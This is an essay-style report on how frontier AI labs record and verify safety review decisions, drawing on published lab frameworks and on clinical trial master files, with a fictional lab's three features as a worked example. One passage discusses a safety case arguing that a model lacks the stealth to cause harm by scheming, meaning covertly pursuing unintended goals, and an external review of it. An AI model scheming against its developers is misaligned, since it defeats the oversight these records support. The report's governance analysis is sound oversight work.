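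Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. It divides its argument into eight claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known problems is low. An expert can dispute each claim separately, which is an advantage over a bare "passed". The report also has a section on the company's review of models before internal use and an assessment of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

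To check a particular launch, an outsider would need the system card and the version of the policy in force that day, as well as the long argument covering several models. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 took effect on 29 April and 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). The company publishes marked-up copies showing what it changed. Some changes affect what counts as a pass, so the results in two successive Risk Reports may not be comparable. The August report, for example, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

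Version 3.2 strengthened the Trust's rights to information. Anthropic allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and it made regular briefings a formal requirement. The power over outside reviews is more valuable than the briefings, because it lets the Trust check what it is told by the company it is supposed to oversee.

The Trust addresses the public directly in a short commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals published with version 3, includes establishing comprehensive records of critical AI development activities. This goal is not a firm commitment, but it suggests that Anthropic's records are not yet comprehensive.

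### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has twice published significant information about its own lapses. When it introduced version 2 of its policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It had also been unclear about how and where staff should note changes to the provisional tests named in the first version. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair. But if staff replace a test without noting the change in an agreed place, a later reader may be unable to tell whether the lab ran the test it had promised.

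The other, more serious disclosure was an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards, revealed in its August Risk Report, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The classifiers meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

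A director could have read an accurate description of these classifiers without learning that they were off for a whole group of users. A list of deployments, like the one that could have exposed Microsoft's test in India, could have shown this if it had also recorded where the classifiers were running.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a fact that damages its reputation. But a company can disclose only the lapses it finds, and it can choose to omit some. A lab that has published no lapses might have an excellent compliance record, or it might not be looking very hard for lapses.

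### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind describes its approval process less precisely. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff test whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a severe risk without safeguards. If a model reaches that level, they write a safety case, and an "appropriate corporate governance body" must find it adequate before general release. The framework lists three internal councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, as examples of bodies that could approve the company's response when tests show a model approaching the level.

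The councils named are only examples, so an outsider cannot tell which council reviewed a given model. None of them is the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that version of the framework describes no equivalent of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust. Google DeepMind has since revised it, so the arrangements may have changed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that all three labs intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given particular bodies more definite powers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first outside assessors to work inside the company.

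### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. The team published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, along with quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each.

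Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and this combination of best practices was widest for governance, which includes board oversight and audit, where the median was 20% and the combination would have scored 75%.

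Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, a unit that checks a company's controls and reports to the board independently of management. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a position in detail. Stelling and colleagues also found that vague commitments made it difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept". Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would act "as appropriate". If a lab has promised only to consider a pause, even complete records cannot show that continuing broke the promise.

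The study scored published text, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its text. A company that scored zero for internal audit may still have auditors. OpenAI's audits of its incident records, for instance, appear in the G7 questionnaire but not in the *Preparedness Framework*. A high score can also mislead, since a company may ignore a well-written rule. The researchers mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

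The ranking is already somewhat dated, because Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* appeared later. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish a list of changes with reasons, which addresses one of the study's criticisms, that companies had weakened commitments without explaining why. The framework also provides for compliance reviews and a yearly assessment of the framework itself. But OpenAI's legal department has a large part in deciding when the framework needs to change, and the document does not assign compliance checks to an internal audit unit that reports to the board.

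### What an outsider can reconstruct about one release

The table applies these published rules and reports to a single release. "Not published" means the lab has described or promised a record but keeps all or most of it private. "Unknown" means the public rules described above do not establish whether the record exists. An outsider usually cannot conclude that a lab did not record something unless the lab admits it, as Anthropic did in 2024, or an inspector has access to the files.

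| What an outsider wants to know | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tests found | Published in a system card, sometimes with redactions; dated posts for Astra | Published in a system card and Risk Report, with some redactions | Published in summary in a model card |
| Why the lab accepted the remaining risk | Reasons published in summary; full written justification not published | Published in a Risk Report that covers several models | Safety case not published in full |
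| What the internal reviewers recommended | SAG's decision and reasoning recorded; full record not published | Under version 2, internal feedback went to the board and Trust; not published | Unknown |
| Who made the final decision | Chief executive or a delegate, subject to the committee; whether a signed entry exists is unknown | Under version 2, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; whether a signed entry exists is unknown | An internal council, but which one is unknown |
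| What the board or equivalent body saw | Not published | Trust receives regular briefings; contents not published | Unknown |
| Whether any feature skipped review | Unknown, unless someone referred the case to the SAG | Unknown, unless Anthropic finds and discloses a lapse | Unknown |

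## Stating a safety review claim so that it can be checked

The fictional lab from the earlier sections releases version 4.1 of its model on 16 March with three new features. Feature A summarises long documents. Feature B browses the web and runs code for the user. Feature C lets business customers fine-tune the model, or train it further, on their own data. A week after the launch, management shows the board a slide with one line: "Features A, B and C passed safety review."

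The reviewers approved A on 2 March. They approved B on 9 March, on the condition that a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks ran on every account from launch. On launch day the filter was running for consumers but not for businesses. Nobody sent C to the reviewers, because customers could already fine-tune the previous model and the product team considered C a minor change. The person who wrote the slide may have made an honest mistake, such as hearing that B was approved and assuming that the same review covered C.

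### What "passed" includes

A director cannot check "passed" as a single claim because it combines at least eight, some of which can be true while others are false.

| Claim | Record that would prove it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers examined this model version and configuration | Test reports and a decision record with the same version, instructions, tools and safeguards | The tests used an earlier version, or left out a tool |
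| The review covered this feature, for these users | The scope entry in the decision record | The feature is missing, or more people have access |
| The reviewers used the right criteria | A dated copy of the safety framework they applied | They used an outdated version, or nobody knows which |
| The evidence supported the outcome | Test results that predate the decision | A cited test is missing, unfinished or too late |
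| The reviewers were independent of the product team | A list of reviewers with their jobs, managers and declared interests | A reviewer built the feature or reports to its manager |
| The outcome was approval | A signed decision record | A refusal, a request for more evidence, or no decision |
| Staff met every condition | Dated proof for each condition, checked by someone outside the product team | A condition is open, or holds only for some users |
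| What is live is what the reviewers approved | A deployment log with the version, configuration, users and decision number | The log and the decision record don't match |

Even careful documents can leave several of these unclear. Google DeepMind published a detailed argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also had to supply their own definition of severe harm, and they never established whether anyone had used the argument to decide on deployment or whether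 it was only a research exercise. They still praised the argument as unusually explicit, so a one-line claim on a slide is likely to leave much more unclear.

The record also has to name the version of the criteria, because labs keep revising them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*.

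Reviewers' independence also needs a dated record, because people change jobs and companies reorganise teams. OpenAI's protocols for its first embedded outside assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A lab could ask its internal reviewers for similar disclosures.

Checking that the live system matches the approved one takes more than a version number. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need the model version, the prompt templates, the settings and the controls that determined which customers had access. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can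 confirm that the model file is the same, but not that a safety filter is on.

### The decision record

Ojewale and colleagues propose logging human decisions alongside technical events such as training runs and deployments. Each decision entry lists an owner, a rationale, the models or deployments it applies to, any constraints, and links to the evidence. They built a small software library that prompts the approver for these fields. The library shows that such a log is practical, but it doesn't show that busy executives would fill it in well.

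A frontier lab's safety review needs a few more fields. The record for B might look like this:

| Field | Entry for feature B |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Decision 118, 9 March |
| Model and configuration | Version 4.1 with web browser, code tool and cyberattack filter |
| Feature and users | B, for all consumer and business accounts |
| Criteria | Safety framework, version 3 |
| Evidence | Capability report of 27 February; filter test of 4 March |
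| Reviewers | Five names, with jobs, managers and interests; none from B's product team |
| Outcome | Approved on a condition |
| Condition | Filter on for every account from launch |
| Owner and proof of condition | Head of platform; settings report, checked by the security team |
| Judgement | Reasons, uncertainty and dissent |
| End of approval | 9 September, or earlier if a listed event occurs |
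| Signature | The person with authority to decide |

When one group recommends and someone else decides, as at OpenAI, the record needs an entry from each. If the approval is conditional, the record also needs a later, dated entry with proof that the condition was met. Otherwise, a conditional approval can easily be reported to the board as an unconditional one.

### Why "no review was needed" needs a signature

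An exemption has the same practical effect as an approval, because the feature reaches users, and the judgement to exempt can be wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can bring an existing model back under review. Under a similar rule, C would at least have been a candidate for review.

The same framework contains a presumption in the other direction. If OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that was below the High threshold, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but somebody has to decide that no such reason exists, and an exemption record shows who made that decision.

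A missing approval can mean that the feature was exempt, that someone forgot the review, or that someone avoided it. If a lab loses the record of an approval, test reports and meeting notes may still show that a review took place. An exemption may leave no other trace, so it needs a signed record at least as much as an approval does. The record should contain:

- the feature, model version, configuration and users
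- the rule that allows the exemption, and the version of the framework it comes from
- the facts that make the rule apply
- the number of any earlier decision it relies on
- who requested the exemption and who granted it, with the granter outside the product team
- written confirmation from anyone whose advice it cites
- the date it was granted, which must be before launch, and the changes that would end it.

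The confirmation would have settled what OpenAI's senior lawyer had advised about GPT-4 Turbo. An exemption also differs from a waiver, which Ojewale and colleagues describe as permission to depart from a standard control for a limited time or scope. If management had knowingly launched B without the filter on business accounts, the honest way to record that decision would have been as a waiver.

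A lab that makes many small changes a day cannot ask an executive to sign for each one, but it can sign a standing exemption for a narrow class, such as changes to menu wording, and have the deployment system attach the exemption's number automatically. The rule should also cover models that only employees use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal deployment than about public releases.

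### Recording a judgement call

Reviewers often have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. A polished document, especially one written with AI, no longer shows that the person who signed it understood it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose a "Personal Understanding Statement" in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). In it, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system and its setting, the consequences of the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making.

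For each part, the decision-maker notes whether they can explain and defend it themselves or are trusting someone else, and why that trust is reasonable. They then list what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must fill the gap, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. They also note any unease and investigate it. One suggested check is whether dissenting experts' views appear in the file or have been "smoothed away".

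The team worked through the method for a fictional robotics company and for the argument of a book about AI and human extinction. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone, so there is no evidence yet that the method improves decisions. A full statement may also be too long for a routine release. A shorter version for B could have four entries:

- **Reasons:** With the filter on, the system refused 57 of 60 test requests for help with an attack. Without it, the system refused 31.
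- **Uncertainty:** The panel relied on the security team's view that the 60 requests resembled real ones. The decision depends on this.
- **Dissent:** One reviewer wanted to delay the launch until an outside tester had tried to defeat the filter.
- **What would reverse it:** The filter is off for any group of users, or someone finds a way around it that the lab cannot fix within two days.

The reasons a model passed review matter because models with the same test results can pass on different grounds. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. A director would want to know whether a model passed because it met the usual standard or because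 OpenAI adjusted that standard in response to a competitor.

Writing down in advance what would reverse a decision also makes later changes easier to judge. OpenAI's finding on Astra's cyber capabilities changed within a month as the company gathered more evidence, and there is nothing suspicious about that. But if a finding changes in a way that suits the lab, a reader can compare the new evidence with what the reviewers originally said would change their minds.

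### Turning a safety framework into something checkable

So far, "passed" has meant that a feature met the lab's criteria, but many frameworks are too vague for a yes-or-no answer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of checking whether a lab has followed its framework.

| Method | What the checker does | Case for | Case against |
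|---|---|---|---|
| Use the framework as written | Grades each commitment, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant | Cheap, and easy to compare with the published text | Vague commitments leave much to interpretation |
| Turn it into a list of controls | Tests whether specific measures are in place | Clear tasks for staff, and specific faults to fix | Costly to set up, and can be too rigid for new risks |
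| Grade processes by maturity | Scores each process on a five-level scale, from reactive to optimised | Can handle complex processes and encourages improvement | Costly, rarely used for compliance, and can neglect one-off fixes |

If a framework requires a safety case to remain accurate after deployment, the checker using the first method judges whether it has. Homewood and colleagues show how controls could make the requirement more concrete. The lab would appoint two people to monitor the safety case, review its threat model every quarter and hold a meeting about the case after each release. The checker could then look for the names, the reviews and the meeting notes.

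Their example of maturity grading is a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, a lab makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, which is often the target, it makes forecasts consistently and uses them in management decisions. At the highest level, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters.

For a board checking a particular release, controls are the most useful of the three, because a lab could have a mature review process and still fail to send C through it. Homewood and colleagues also favour controls for their two more demanding approaches, and suggest using the framework as written for a minimal one. However, a checker usually tests a random sample, which could miss C. A lab can avoid this with a control that requires every launch to have a decision or exemption number, since a computer can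 check every launch.

All three methods are for compliance reviews, which check whether the lab followed its framework. A feature can comply fully with a weak framework. An adequacy review checks whether the framework and its application are good enough to manage the risk.

### What a safety case adds and leaves unproved

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other safety-critical industries later adopted it.

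The main claim for B might be that it is safe enough for consumers and businesses while the filter is running. Supporting claims would be that the filter blocks most dangerous requests and that staff catch the rest in time. The decision record shows that the reviewers approved B. The safety case adds the reasons why that approval might have been right, so an expert can challenge a particular step in the argument. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists faults that an expert can find this way, including selective use of evidence and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

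A well-organised argument can still rest on a weak premise. Google DeepMind's case assumed that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges this assumption with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment caused 45 minutes of errors that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. These accidents show that one change can get through ordinary controls and cause enormous damage without any stealth, although they don't show that a scheming model would succeed.

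The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The review took about four person-months, which few labs would want to add to a release schedule.

A safety case does not prove that anyone approved the system or that its safeguards are running. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents represent "intended designs rather than operational implementations". B's safety case could be excellent and still describe a filter that is off for every business customer. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. They criticise much work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering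 decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests.

### The one-line claim as a table

With the component claims separated, management's slide becomes a table that a director can read in a few minutes.

| Claim | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and configuration | 4.1, as tested | 4.1 with filter, as tested | 4.1 tested, but not after customer fine-tuning |
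| Feature and users | A, all accounts | B, all accounts | No scope on record |
| Criteria | Framework version 3 | Framework version 3 | None applied |
| Evidence | Capability report | Capability report and filter test | None for C |
| Independent reviewers | Five, none from the product team | Five, none from the product team | None |
| Outcome | Approved, 2 March | Approved on a condition, 9 March | No decision and no exemption |
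| Conditions met | No conditions | No: filter off for business accounts | Not applicable |
| Live system matches approval | Yes | Not for business accounts | No approval to match |
| **Accurate summary** | **Passed** | **Condition not met** | **Not reviewed** |

The problem with B appears only in the rows on conditions and the live system, which someone has to fill in after the review. The other entries are in order, so a director who looked only at the outcome would probably accept B. For C, the blank scope and outcome entries show that no review took place, though the model's general capability report could easily give the impression that one did.

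### When an approval lapses

The table is accurate only for the day someone completes it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about AI that controls robots and other machines, warns that a deployment claim "can lapse without an obvious failure". It lists fine-tuning, new users, new tools and newly discovered hazards among the possible causes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise treats a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

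A workable rule for a lab would be:

**An approval covers only the model version, configuration, feature, users and safeguards in its decision record. If any of these changes, the approval lapses for the changed deployment unless an authorised person has signed a new decision or exemption before the change goes live. It also lapses if a condition fails, if an event listed as grounds for reversal occurs, or when it expires.**

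If the lab fine-tunes version 4.1 to make it better at coding, B's approval does not automatically cover the new version. The reviewers could exempt it if tests show no significant gain in dangerous capabilities. If the lab gives A to a new group of users, the model file and its hash stay the same, but the scope entry no longer matches. If an engineer switches off B's filter, the approval lapses at once for everyone affected, even without a new release. Anthropic's filters were off for some contractor chats for 11 months, so a lab cannot assume that somebody will notice when a filter is off.

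A new version of the safety framework does not change the deployed system, so the approval can stand as a pass under the old version, provided that management tells the board so and decides by a set date whether to review the feature again.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes a looser approach. Further training, a new integration or a serious incident can prompt the company to update its report on a model covered by EU law, and it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. This avoids a lot of paperwork, but an old assessment can stay in effect between the company's six-monthly checks on its most capable models without anyone deciding that it should. The stricter rule requires someone to take responsibility for letting the approval continue.

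The stricter rule need not require a full review for every change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analysing the impact of each safety-relevant change, with targeted tests for minor ones and a renewed evaluation for major ones. But a series of minor changes, each reasonably exempt from full review, can add up to a very different product. An expiry date limits this problem if the reviewers then compare the live system with the one they originally approved, not just with the previous version.

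## Building the review file on the model of the trial master file

A director who wants to check the table of claims about features A, B and C needs the records behind it in one place. The trial master file (TMF) is meant to meet the same need for clinical trial inspectors. It is a good model for a lab's review file, the indexed collection of every record expected for one safety review.

The most useful part of the trial master file to copy is its list of expected records, which the lab would fix before the work starts. Without that list, a board can't tell which records are missing from the file. Toner could have answered her question about the GPT-4 features from an index with a line for each approval.

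### The reconstruction test and the essential records

A trial master file is good enough if someone who was not involved can reconstruct the trial from it. *Content, management and archiving of the clinical trial master file* (2018), guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, requires records of what staff did, what they decided and why. An inspector should be able to follow these records "without the need for additional explanation" from the people who ran the trial. A lab's file would meet the same standard if a director could find out from it what happened to feature B without asking the executive who said the feature had passed.

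The records themselves come from a standard for good clinical practice (GCP), which regulators and drug companies agree through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The first part of the current version, E6(R3), took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the latest text is EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Essential records are those that help an inspector judge whether the sponsor and the doctors followed the rules and whether the results are reliable. An appendix gives 28 criteria for recognising them, and several would suit an AI lab with little change:

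- correspondence and meeting notes about important decisions
- the membership and decisions of any committee that approved the trial
- proof that the sponsor met the conditions of an approval
- evidence that tests and computer systems were fit for purpose.

Feature B lacks proof of conditions. The ICH rules also make it harder to report a conditional approval as a full one, because the ethics committee that reviews a trial has to record which documents it looked at, the date of its decision, and whether that decision was an approval, a demand for changes before approval, a refusal, or the withdrawal of an earlier approval.

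Earlier versions of the standard relied more on a list of documents, which some sponsors took to be complete. In *Inspecting clinical trials* (2015), an inspector from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) called this a common misunderstanding, because the listed documents give only "half of the story". The emails in which people made key decisions were often missing. When inspectors said they would record a problem, the sponsor could often produce emails that explained it, and nobody knew why those emails weren't already in the file.

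E6(R3) still has a list, but the criteria matter more. Citeline, which covers the drug industry, reports that this more flexible approach is meant to improve quality and efficiency but may lead companies and inspectors to argue over whether documentation is adequate.

The new list requires sponsors to keep the listed records only if somebody produced them. An asterisk marks those that should generally exist before a trial starts, such as the signed protocol and the ethics committee's approval. Sponsors may also draw up their own list of expected records in advance. Feature C would comply with the sponsors' rule, because nobody produced any records for it. A lab's list should instead be compulsory, with a signed explanation for any record that staff decide not to make.

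### Splitting the file between two holders

A trial has one trial master file, divided into two parts. The sponsor keeps one part, and the investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at a hospital or clinic, keeps the other. Some records belong in only one part. For example, the sponsor holds the master list that assigns patients to treatments, while the investigator holds the signed consent forms and the list that links code numbers to patients' names.

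The split protects patients' privacy and stops doctors from learning who is getting which treatment. It also keeps the sponsor from solely controlling the evidence for its own results. EMA warns that investigators who upload their documents to a sponsor's system may lose control of them, and advises naming the investigator as their owner in the contract. If the sponsor arranges storage for the investigator's part, the documents should go to the archive without passing through the sponsor.

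At a lab, the safety panel could keep the originals of its recommendations and outside testers the originals of their reports, while the product team worked from copies. If management's file listed B as "approved" and the panel's listed it as "approved on a condition", anyone who compared the two would find the discrepancy, as with the notes and minutes of Karnofsky's vote at OpenAI.

Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation to run all or part of a trial, but they remain responsible for it. EMA therefore wants the contract to settle who holds which records, who can see them, how long each party keeps them and what happens if a party goes out of business. If a partner launches a lab's models, as Microsoft did in India, the lab would need similar terms with that partner.

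The two parts of the file don't have to be two systems. In *Trial Master Files*, a 2016 presentation, senior MHRA inspector Andy Fisher gave the extreme example of a sponsor that identified more than 40 electronic systems "relevant to the TMF". MHRA accepts the use of several systems and suggests a single map that lists every essential document and where to find it. For a lab, making such a map is much easier than moving every test log into a new database.

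### Deadlines, quality checks and retention

EU law requires a trial master file to contain its essential documents "at all times". EMA takes this to mean that staff should file documents promptly during the trial, and it expects sponsors to write down their own deadlines. Sponsors should also regularly check that documents are present, filed on time, in the right place and correctly indexed, and review the audit trail, the automatic log of changes to the file.

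These internal checks matter because an inspector may not come for years. According to Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *MHRA Regulatory Inspection* (2026), the trust's inspection in March 2024 was its first in ten years. It led to two critical findings, one on the trust's oversight of its trials and one on how it monitored drug safety.

Someone also has to open the documents, since an index can list a record as filed even when it is blank or uninformative. In 2019–20, MHRA inspected a unit that runs early trials, in which doctors meet to decide whether the next group of volunteers can have a higher dose. The minutes of one meeting showed that the unit knew some of its data came from failed laboratory runs. But MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2023) notes that the records did not reflect the reasons a doctor later gave inspectors for going ahead.

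Inspectors expect to look through the file themselves. MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* requires the sponsor to give them direct access to every system that makes up the TMF, including emails. Sponsors often provide an expert to operate the software, but MHRA considers this unnecessary once inspectors have had basic training, just as they need no help to read a paper file. A lab could give whoever checks a release a read-only account instead of a folder that management has assembled.

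The EU requires sponsors to keep the trial master file for at least 25 years after the trial. MHRA's *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records* sets the same period for trials whose sponsors applied on or after 28 April 2026, up from five years. The sponsor must name a person responsible for the archive, and if the sponsor closes, its duty to keep the records passes to the chief investigator. In 2016, MHRA issued an infringement notice to David Connell, a doctor who confirmed that he had kept no data or documents from the trials in question. MHRA said that nobody could now verify the published conclusions.

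Keeping the file for twenty-five years may be excessive for a chatbot feature, but one or two years would be too short. Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* were still being questioned in 2026 about approvals from 2022 and 2023. A lab could count the retention period from the date it withdraws a model from use. People may never stop using a model whose weights anyone can download, so the lab would need a fixed period instead.

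### What inspectors found in real files

MHRA grades its findings as critical, major or other. A finding can be critical because patients were at risk or the data are unreliable. The TMF can also justify a critical finding on its own if it "is not readily available or accessible", or is so incomplete that it cannot form the basis of an inspection and impedes the inspectors. MHRA refers critical findings to a special group, which can order an early reinspection, suspend a trial's authorisation or pursue a prosecution.

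Fisher gave three years of figures for commercial sponsors:

| Year | Sponsor inspections | With TMF findings | Grade of those findings | Inspections needing extra days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 19 | 84% | 31% major | 10% |
| 2013–14 | 22 | 82% | 78% major | 35% |
| 2014–15 | 11 | 82% | 67% major, 22% critical | 17% |

More than four in five sponsors had some fault in their TMF each year. The grades became more severe, but this does not necessarily mean the files got worse, because MHRA had changed its definition of "critical" to include an unusable TMF.

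Later reports describe each critical finding separately. MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2018) covers 2016–17, when two of 15 commercial sponsors had a critical finding for their trial master file. In 2018–19 it was two of eight, according to MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2021), and in 2019–20 it was none of seven. These numbers are small, and MHRA chooses many of the organisations it inspects based on risk, so the average sponsor may do better.

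The newest European figures count findings instead of inspections. EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025) lists 335 major or critical findings from inspections of 67 sites in 2024, mostly hospitals and clinics. It classes 41 of the findings, including two critical ones, as faults with essential documents, the largest subcategory in the three main groups of findings. One site could account for several of the 41, so they cannot be compared with Fisher's percentages. Still, keeping a complete file remains difficult even in an industry with decades of practice and a regulator that can halt its trials, so a lab starting from nothing should expect gaps.

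In a case from 2016–17, inspectors at a contract research organisation selected three trials and could not reconstruct any of them. They had to return four months later. Staff needed all of that time to complete the three files, and created or uploaded more than 3,000 documents for one trial and more than 5,000 for another. MHRA found that the organisation had used its electronic trial master file to store finished documents rather than to manage the trial as it went along.

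The other case was much like a model release. A supplier had released a new version of its software for recording trial data, but inspectors could not reconstruct how it had designed, built, tested and released that version. The final specifications were missing, and those on file were not the versions cited in the validation report. Staff had chosen which functions to include during planning meetings but kept no formal record of those decisions. Inspectors selected functions that the supplier classed as critical to the business, and could not tell whether they were in the release or had been tested. A director who asked about feature C would be in the same position.

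One sponsor in 2018–19 had an official TMF on paper that the trial team couldn't use, so the team worked from an electronic "shadow TMF" instead. Many documents in the shadow TMF never reached the official file. A lab can avoid this by running the review from the review file, where the panel reads the test results and signs its decision.

### An index for a model release

The index below applies these ideas to version 4.1 of our fictional lab's model, which launched on 16 March. The lab opens a file for every feature on its deployment list, whether or not anyone has requested a review. Each file should have 20 records by 23 March, when management presents its slide to the board. Feature A's file is complete, and the last column shows which records are missing from the other two.

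| Stage | Record | Owner | Due | Missing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Feature description, users and launch date | Product manager | When the feature joins the release plan | C |
| Plan | Request for a review or an exemption | Product manager | 30 days before launch | C |
| Plan | Safety framework in force (shared by all features) | Safety office | 30 days before launch | – |
| Plan | Reviewers' names, jobs, managers and interests | Safety office | Before the review starts | C |
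| Test | Test plan, with pass marks | Evaluation lead | Before the first test | C |
| Test | Model version and configuration tested | Evaluation lead | Day of the first test | C |
| Test | Capability report for version 4.1 (shared by all features) | Evaluation lead | Before the panel meets | – |
| Test | Results for this feature, including failed runs | Evaluation lead | Before the panel meets | C |
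| Test | Safeguard test results, or a note that none apply | Security team | Before the panel meets | C |
| Test | Outside testers' report, or a note that there were none | Evaluation lead | Before the panel meets | B, C |
| Decide | Argument that the feature is safe enough | Safety lead | Before the panel meets | C |
| Decide | Reviewers' questions and the answers | Panel secretary | 2 days after the meeting | B, C |
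| Decide | Minutes | Panel secretary | 2 days after the meeting | B, C |
| Decide | Panel's recommendation, with any dissent | Panel chair | Day of the meeting | C |
| Decide | Decision record or exemption record | Person with authority to decide | Before launch | C |
| Release | Proof that each condition was met, or a note that there were none | Owner of the condition | Before launch | B, C |
| Release | Monitoring plan, with events that would reopen the review | Safety lead | Before launch | B, C |
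| Release | Check of live settings against the decision record | Security team | Launch day | B, C |
| Release | Deployment log entry | Platform team (automatic) | Launch day | – |
| Release | Safety information given to users | Product manager | Launch day | C |

Some lines can be filled with a note instead of a report. If no outside tester took part, the evaluation lead has to write that down, because a blank could also mean that somebody left out a tester's unwelcome report. Incident reports, changes and renewed approvals would add more lines after launch.

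The index has the same weakness as the old ICH list, because staff may think the 20 records it lists are all they need. An email argument about whether B's filter works belongs in the file even though the index doesn't list it. The lab can check for missing records by asking someone who took no part in the release to reconstruct the release from the file alone.

### How 62% hides an unreviewed feature

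Feature A has all 20 of its records (100%), B has 14 of 20 (70%) and C has 3 of 20 (15%). The combined figure is 37 of 60, or 62%. A director who saw only that figure might conclude that the whole release was somewhat behind with its paperwork.

Even 15% makes C look better documented than it is, because nobody has filed anything about C in particular. The safety framework and the capability report cover the whole release, and the deployment system wrote the log entry automatically.

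The total would look even better if the safety office opened files only for the features that product teams sent to it. C would then have no file and no expected records, and the lab would report 34 of 40, or 85%. Skipping a review would raise the score, so the number of expected records has to come from the deployment list, not the list of reviews.

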